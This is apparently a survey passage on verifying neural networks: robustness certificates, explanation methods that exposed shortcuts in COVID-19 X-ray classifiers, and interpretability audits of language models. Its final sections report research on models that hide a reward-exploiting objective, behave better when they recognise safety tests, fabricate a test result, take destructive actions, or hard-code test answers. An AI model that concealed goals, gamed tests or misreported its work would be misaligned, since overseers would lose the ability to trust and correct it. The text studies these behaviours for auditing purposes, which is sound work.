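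In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) try to learn the relevant changes from data. For each image, they find the 500 most similar training images, measure how these differ from one another, and add noise mainly along those differences. In one test, a network had to decide whether people in photographs were smiling. At a noise setting of 0.5, certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 45% for standard smoothing.

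These figures are hard to compare because the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two methods. The new guarantee covers only combinations of the differences found among the similar images, so an attacker can make another kind of change. Niazi and colleagues also keep the shape of the noise fixed when the image changes. In use, an altered image could have different neighbours and so receive different noise, which the guarantee does not cover. Sun and colleagues addressed the same difficulty for the noise level, but a comparable proof for the shape of the noise would be harder.

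### Certifying a failure rate instead

Engineers may care less about the worst possible change to an image than about how often random disturbances cause an error. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that the frequency of errors is the more practical concern when nobody is attacking the system. Smoothing also uses random noise, but Zhao classes it with worst-case methods because it gives a radius within which no change to the image alters the prediction.

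In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying high-risk AI systems by their failure rates. A public authority would first have to state openly what failure probability is acceptable and what range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then show by sampling that the system meets the limit. Sampling needs no access to the network's parameters and, unlike smoothing, tests the system as it will be used.

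The sampling relies on two existing tools. *RoMA* (2021) describes the first, which repeatedly adds random disturbances to one input and records the highest score among the wrong classes each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often a wrong class would exceed a chosen threshold. The second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of the same class.

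RoMA's main weakness is its reliance on a fitted normal distribution to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly. A few thousand scores may look normal and still provide almost no evidence about events that happen once in a billion times. If the scores do not fit a normal distribution even after the transformation, RoMA gives no result. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can also miss a small region of dangerous inputs. The theorem behind smoothing avoids both the reliance on a normal distribution and the risk of missing a region, because it needs only the share of votes and covers every change within the radius.

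Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system limited to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Existing results are far from that limit. In tests on CIFAR-10, *gRoMA* (2023) reports robustness scores of 99.52% to 99.91%, depending on the class, or roughly one to five failures per thousand disturbed images. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values, but one percentage point is ten million times the proposed limit.

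More sampling is unlikely to close this gap. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average. For an error of at most t with 99% confidence, it requires

n = ln(100)/(2t²)

samples. If t is 10⁻⁹, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take some 73,000 years at a million samples per second. Levy and Perl note that the inequality is very conservative, and a direct test without a single failure would need only about 4.6 billion independent samples. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

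## Chest X-ray classifiers examined with explanation methods

A network can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and neither a robustness certificate nor a measured failure rate is likely to reveal this. A classifier that recognises a disease by a label one hospital puts on its X-rays can be accurate and stable on that hospital's images but useless elsewhere. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. They use explanation methods, a form of post-hoc analysis, to investigate what a trained network's answers depend on. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) applied several of these methods to networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

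### Accuracy that did not transfer

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported high accuracy for neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and DeGrave and colleagues trained their own in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because each source contained only one kind of image, any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

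They also built a second dataset that seemed less prone to this problem, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from one region of Spain. They then tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They report an AUC above 0.99 within each dataset. When networks trained on one dataset were tested on the other, the AUC was only 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the reverse, so the networks lost about half and about 60% of their advantage over guessing, respectively.

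Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the labels might have meant different things, since images published in papers probably show clearer signs of disease than images from patients with a positive laboratory test.

### Markers, borders and shoulders

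To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues drew attribution maps, also called saliency maps or heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where doctors look for the disease. They often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. They also highlighted image edges, shoulders and arrows from published figures.

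The team then trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. These changes showed how the two collections differed, but the classifiers did not necessarily use those differences. The classifiers reliably switched their answers on the generated images, but that did not show which changes caused the switch.

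The most direct evidence came from editing X-rays by hand. When the team swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. Of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, only four raised it more. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

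These figures come from individual images, so they do not measure how often a marker determines the diagnosis. But a side marker has no medical significance, so such a large effect on even one image establishes a fault.

Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut, because some work in many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training and test hospitals, a classifier can exploit it and still pass the external test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on shortcuts.

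### How attribution assigns credit

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output, instead of the loss, with respect to each input. For example, at the point (2, 3), the gradient of f = x₁x₂ is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. These values correctly describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs, but they do not explain how the output came to be 6.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains the difference between the output and the output at a chosen baseline, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline x̄ to the input x in a straight line and accumulates the gradient on the way:

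IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

With a baseline of (0, 0), the steps are:

1. The path runs through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1.
2. On this path, the gradient is 3α for x₁ and 2α for x₂.
3. The average gradient over the path is 1.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.
4. Multiplying by the distance each input has moved gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 for x₁ and 3 × 1 = 3 for x₂.

Each input receives 3, and the sum is 6, exactly the difference between f(2, 3) and f(0, 0). This property is called completeness.

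The result depends on the baseline. With (2, 0) as the baseline, the same method gives 0 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, because x₁ no longer changes. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this problem with expected gradients, which averages the result over many baselines, using negative images from the training data as the baselines.

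Other methods estimate contributions without following a path:

- LIME hides different parts of an image, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. The model's weights are the attributions.
- SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the example, whichever input comes first adds 0 and the second adds 6, so each receives 3 on average.
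- Grad-CAM uses the last layer of a network that still records positions in the image, and produces a coarse heatmap.

### Testing for a human concept

A heatmap can show that a region matters, but not which property of it does. Concept-based analysis starts from something people can name, such as a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. An analyst collects images with and without drains, records the network's internal activations for each, and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from their activations. If the probe works on new images, the network represents drains in some form.

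A network may represent a concept without using it. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore calculates whether a small step along the concept's direction in activation space would raise an image's score for a class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images whose score would rise.

It is a realistic concern that a classifier might rely on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 in images with drains and 0.77 in those without. Such a network does worst on patients who have not yet been treated and so most need a diagnosis.

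Pedersen and colleagues used 17 probes to predict the disease from successive layers of MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text. In the later layers, the probes' confidence was higher for disease-free images with a drain than for those without one, which they interpret as a sign of a shortcut. This evidence is weak because they measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, which does not show whether a probe predicted disease or no disease. The drain labels were also unreliable, as three of the five images they inspected contained a drain despite a "no drain" label.

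### Checks with randomised networks

A heatmap can look sensible even when it depends little on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. The other trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them. If a map barely changes in either case, it cannot explain what the original network learned.

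Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects and needs no training.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map long afterwards. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the outline of the input image appears in the map. An engineer who judges by eye could mistake a map from an untrained network for a real explanation.

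*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. Even guided backpropagation passed on tasks where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. A failed check therefore does not rule out a method for all uses, and a pass shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

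DeGrave and colleagues could recognise a side marker as irrelevant once they saw it highlighted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues investigated what happens when users do not know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. Adding the tag to other images caused networks trained on this data to assign at least 85% of them to the pre-puberty class.

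The team scored how similar attribution maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On this measure, two random images score far below 0.1. For hand X-rays with the tag, maps of the faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81, but maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run an experiment such as the marker swap, but it does not prove that the network uses the tag.

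None of the attribution methods reliably revealed a shortcut based on background blur. TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag when the team tested for it, but it also missed the blur. When the team tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV's results for faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image.

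| Participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. The medians are slightly more favourable, since maps and TCAV scores lowered the faulty network's median rating by a point even among people who had no warning. But a rating of 3 means "undecided", which would not be enough to keep a faulty classifier out of a hospital. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

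Later work tries to rely less on people inspecting individual maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) groups maps from many images by the objects they highlight, and reports shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare maps statistically because a network can detect traits such as sex from cues that people cannot see.

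Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, a widely used collection of chest X-rays. It is not obvious how a heatmap could show a difference in contrast across the whole image. The same test found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals, which suggests that careful data collection can prevent some of them.

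### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit that applies to every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

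Two functions of one input show the problem:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 2 for each. But g rises to 3 at x = 1 and then falls, so increasing x slightly from 2 raises f and lowers g. The attribution is positive for both functions and doesn't show this difference.

The theorem extends this to any two kinds of behaviour within a chosen distance of an input. Suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide which kind a network has. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting the behaviour in any network that has it, and specificity is the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out in any network that does not. The theorem states that

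specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves the same result. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image or a varied set of training images normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave one way near the input and follow other straight-line pieces further away, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

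This is a worst-case result over all functions that a network could represent, and training may rarely produce the functions that cause the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are less informative about a large highlighted region such as a side marker.

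Their alternative is to change the input and run the network again. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, n random trials will detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance for one input. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs together need roughly 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Brute-force testing is therefore practical only when someone already suspects a few features. Attribution can identify candidate features, and trials like the marker swap can test them.

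*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that popular attribution methods give importance to inputs with no statistical link to the correct answer. For example, a network might use the brightness of a corner of the X-ray to correct for exposure. An attribution that highlights the corner would correctly show what the network uses, but a doctor could mistake the corner for a sign of disease.

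Equally accurate networks can also rely on different inputs. *Signal or noise?* reports a correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps of heart-trace classifiers that differed only in the random start of their training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each network, stable across equally good networks, and complete. Explanations of a classifier may therefore no longer apply after it is retrained.

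### Warning of errors at a new hospital

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether heatmaps look wrong when a classifier's answer is wrong, which would let hospitals use them to catch individual mistakes. The study used two networks trained on NIH images. Each made 303,768 decisions on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. When a network reported a finding, it was wrong in 47% to 66% of cases, depending on the network and the site.

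Each map's score is the share of the map inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. The table shows how well this score separated correct findings from false ones for the convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, with 0.5 again equal to guessing. The last column shows the effect of adding the map score to a detector that already used the network's confidence and its consistency on mirrored images.

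| Site | Confidence alone | Map alone | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

In Hanoi, the map carried some information but made the combined detector worse. At the NIH, false findings had been slightly more common when the map was concentrated on the chest, so the detector had learned to treat such maps as a sign of a false finding. In Hanoi, this relation was reversed. Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of diseases, which nobody would know before installing the system.

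These maps had passed a randomisation check, so they depended on what the networks had learned. But a confident false finding, like a correct one, usually relies on something inside the chest. Chapagai and colleagues also note that, for this type of network, the full map adds up to the class score apart from a constant. The map rearranges the evidence behind the answer, so it cannot independently check that answer.

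The study tested only one summary of each map and did not have radiologists use the maps, so trained readers might notice more. Even so, in a Stanford benchmark, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for only 57.5% of the findings, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists. The convolutional network detected just 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the NIH, because its decision threshold no longer suited the data. A doctor who sees heatmaps only for reported findings would get no warning of the missed cases.

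### The dispute over high-stakes use

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations added to a model afterwards only approximate it, and that high-stakes decisions need models people can interpret directly. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warned that such explanations offer "false hope" in medicine, because they seem to provide understanding without a reliable basis for it.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that science has always learned from simplified models, and that an approximate explanation can justify a belief if researchers know its limits and test what it suggests. Oh also distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the part of the world it describes. For example, a heatmap of a heart trace might lead a researcher to a new sign of disease, and later experiments could confirm the sign even if the heatmap described the network poorly.

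This is a good defence of explanations in research, where the conclusion rests on the experiment. It helps much less with a decision about one patient, since a doctor usually cannot run an experiment before acting on the answer. It also does not settle the question for assurance, which concerns the network itself.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) set conditions for trusting an explanation of the network. Each method should give consistent results in similar cases, and different methods should agree. They acknowledge that all the methods can agree and still be wrong. The chest X-ray maps from different methods often disagree. For the convolutional network, Chapagai and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 between the scores from Grad-CAM and SHAP, but only 0.06 to 0.45 between LIME and the other two.

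Separating the task of finding faults from the task of showing that none exist resolves much of the disagreement. For finding faults, an explanation only has to suggest where to look. DeGrave and colleagues needed only one convincing swap of a side marker to show that something was wrong, and the swap would have been just as convincing if a lucky guess had prompted it. Engineers can then turn the fault into a safety requirement, such as that replacing a side marker must never change the diagnosis, and test the classifier against it on every image they have.

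Heatmaps that show no fault support a much weaker claim than heatmaps that show one. A shortcut may be absent from the images examined, it may be a difference in contrast that no heatmap displays, or the reader may not recognise it as irrelevant. DeGrave and colleagues wanted explainable AI to be a prerequisite for clinical use. It is reasonable to require developers to search for shortcuts, but a regulator who accepted clean heatmaps as evidence of a sound classifier would be using explanation methods for the purpose they have served worst.

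## A language model audited through its internal activations

DeGrave and colleagues could swap the side marker on an X-ray, but an auditor of a language model rarely knows which part of an input to change or which fault to look for, because the model accepts any text. Some researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. To test whether this reveals unsuspected faults, they deliberately train a fault into a model and ask other people to find it.

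### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, described the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a language model can raise its score by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues made a model that did this as a general aim:

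1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of these biases.
3. They trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

The finished model also exploited the other five biases. These appeared only in the documents, and the model never received a reward for exploiting them, so it had probably learned a general objective rather than just 47 separate behaviors.

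Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its parameters and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it inputs and read the outputs. Only the first three teams found the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways and used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into components that people can often interpret. One such prompt makes the model write the user's next message instead of an answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can reveal information that a model has learned to withhold as an assistant. With the autoencoders, teams found components that responded to text about the biases of reward models.

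The audit succeeded, but it does not show how much the activations contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the parameters. That data included documents that described the biases outright, which an auditor of an ordinary model cannot count on.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token by an activation x, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. One explanation is that the network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, with each concept represented as a direction that involves many of the numbers.

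A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It has many more units, called features, than x has numbers. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the active features:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

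‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which trains the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few features. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the directions.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. Using the third alone gives a lower penalty because the total activity is 5 instead of 7.

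The penalty also shrinks the feature activities. If λ is 2, the third feature's activity z minimises (5 − z)² + 2z, which gives 4 instead of 5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) changed the design to reduce such side effects.

Using an SAE is post-hoc analysis. A language model that is itself trained to be sparse counts as a network restricted by design.

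### One feature in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers now use these tools on models they are about to release. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When its output stated that a scenario was a test, the model rarely did anything harmful. Recognising a test might also affect the model's behaviour without appearing in its output.

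Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how researchers found and tested the relevant features:

1. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model, saved partway through the later stages of training, and checked that it also worked on other snapshots.
2. They ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same test scenarios and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
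3. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most and the output tokens they made more likely. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people wrote some themselves.
4. They inhibited selected features and observed what the model did.

Inhibiting a feature means subtracting some amount α of its direction d from the activation at every token:

x′ = x − αd

One feature, which the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content", rose strongly. It responded to false statements and made words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely. In one scenario, the model had to build a content filter and could improve its score by using personal data marked "do not use". The normal model refused to use the data. When the researchers inhibited the feature, the model trained on the data and stated in its output that this broke the rules.

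Anthropic found the same tendency across many scenarios, which matters because two transcripts could differ by chance. Inhibiting features linked to tests and fiction could increase misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. The size of the effect depended on the scenario and the feature.

The labels deserve less confidence than the intervention. The feature that rose most in scenarios about financial crime was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". It may respond to role play in general, or the label may be wrong. Many other highly ranked features concerned colons, word fragments and document formatting, and the researchers had to choose which features to pursue.

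The features also explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers took ten answers to each of 100 test scenarios and tried to predict from the features alone which answers were misaligned. Among answers that did not mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

Even so, Anthropic concluded from this evidence that recognising tests accounted for part of the model's apparent improvement over its predecessors, so the tests may have underestimated the risk in real use. No version with inhibited features behaved worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, and the company still judged the model very likely to be among the most trustworthy released, but it called for more realistic tests. Such a finding is useful in a safety case because it shows how far other evidence can be trusted.

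The researchers also looked for features related to deception among those that had changed during training, and found none. They warned that this did not rule out deception.

### Following features through a single input

An SAE on one layer shows what the model represents there but not how it uses that information later. Circuit tracing tries to follow how one feature influences another. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in 2025.

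They replace some of the model's components with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. They then run one input and hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how information moves between tokens. With these parts fixed, each feature influences later ones through simple multiplication:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × fixed weight between the two

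For example, the prompt may ask for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature that makes the model output "Austin", so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "name a capital" feature contributes another 1.5, the later feature receives 3.5 in total. A graph of the largest contributions shows one route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

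The graph is only a hypothesis, because the transcoders do not reproduce the model perfectly. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as the marker swap on the X-rays, except that the change takes place inside the network.

Researchers using circuit tracing reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The version of the model with transcoders gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of cases. Because the method fixes the attention pattern, it does not explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Each graph covers a single input, so even a correct graph does not show that the model processes other inputs the same way.

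### Activations in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports experiments with these graphs and with activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model that uses ordinary words to answer questions about another model's activations. Questioning an oracle is more convenient than searching through thousands of features, but the auditor has to trust another language model.

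According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the audit of Claude Mythos Preview still used SAE features, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Readers can easily mistake such labels for the model's motives. A feature that responds to text about guilt could be active simply because the scenario involves guilt, so an auditor still needs to intervene on the feature to find out what it does.

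In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activations indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. This changed the explanation of a known behaviour. If the analysis is right, the model did not simply misunderstand the rules, so clearer rules alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

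Later that month, Anthropic found that it could largely distinguish tests from real use by looking at Claude Sonnet 5's activations. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest, so the company treated this as a trend to watch.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a more automated audit. The auditors used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at a token into a written explanation. A Claude model compared these explanations with transcripts that earlier monitoring had flagged, looking for differences between what the audited model represented and what it wrote. Another step grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

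In one coding session, the model could not run programs, but it wrote two strategies for a game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. The explanations at those tokens described the result as invented. In another case, the model supported a user well over many simulated months, while the explanations described the conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody in it had mentioned grading.

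The fabricated test result is a clear fault, but anyone who knew that the model could not run code could have caught it from the transcript. The explanation of the activations adds evidence that the model represented the claim as false when making it. The conversation about emotional support is more informative, because the output gave little sign of how the model represented the situation. But a written explanation can sound more certain than the activation justifies, and the auditors reported no interventions to test either explanation.

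The audit also concentrated on transcripts that already looked suspicious, and it used activations only from an early snapshot. It could explain known incidents, but it was poorly suited to finding faults that left no visible sign or appeared late in training.

Anthropic judged that none of the findings indicated significant misalignment. In the same card, it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". This was the most consequential change in these assessments, and Anthropic attributed it to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which involved the models' behavior rather than their activations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and tentatively agrees with it.

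### What features leave out

An SAE's reconstruction omits part of every activation. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, it predicted only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An auditor who sees only the features is therefore studying a noticeably worse model.

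A small reconstruction error would not show that an SAE has found the model's features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew what an SAE ought to find. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reproduce most of its input while missing nearly all the features that generated it.

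The features also depend on the training run. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. About 30% of the features were common to different runs. Each run's features may be a useful description of the activations, but an auditor with one SAE may lack the feature that would have revealed the fault.

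A practical comparison made some researchers doubt whether SAEs were worth the effort. The alternative was a linear probe, the kind of classifier that can test whether an X-ray network represents chest drains. Here it used learned weights w and a bias b to estimate the probability of harmful intent from the activation x:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used both SAEs and probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. The SAEs did worse than the probes and needed far more resources. Partly for this reason, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs.

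One possible reason is that a classifier that reads only z cannot use information lost in the reconstruction error, whereas a probe reads all of x. Other tests also favoured simple methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first thought that SAEs helped find misleading correlations and badly labelled data, but then got similar results without them. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team still considered it reasonable to pursue better SAEs, as long as nobody took this as a reason to believe in the current ones.

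These results count against using SAEs to detect a known problem. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs in audits, because a probe needs labelled examples of its target. The teams in Marks and colleagues' study could not have trained a probe for the hidden objective before they suspected it. An SAE needs no labels and could, in principle, suggest where to look. Researchers can test whether it does so better than ordinary questioning.

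### Tests with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues carried out the largest such test. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. They did 16 runs for every model with each set of tools.

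| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer begun for the model, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a separate testing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

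The three best tools need no access to activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. Pushing activations towards honesty did harm, because it often made a model admit to faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

SAEs had one clear success. In a model trained to oppose AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight with an SAE. The active features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. But on the same model, it found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two methods that did not use activations.

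In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it. One model had learned to write programs that merely returned a test's expected answers. The SAE showed features related to the format of programming contests, yet the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have done better, so Sheshadri and colleagues measured how useful the tools were to this investigator, not their full potential. The SAE may also have been at a disadvantage because it was a public one made for the Llama model as it was before anyone planted the behaviours.

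The effect of the five tools that use activations depended heavily on how a behaviour was planted. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

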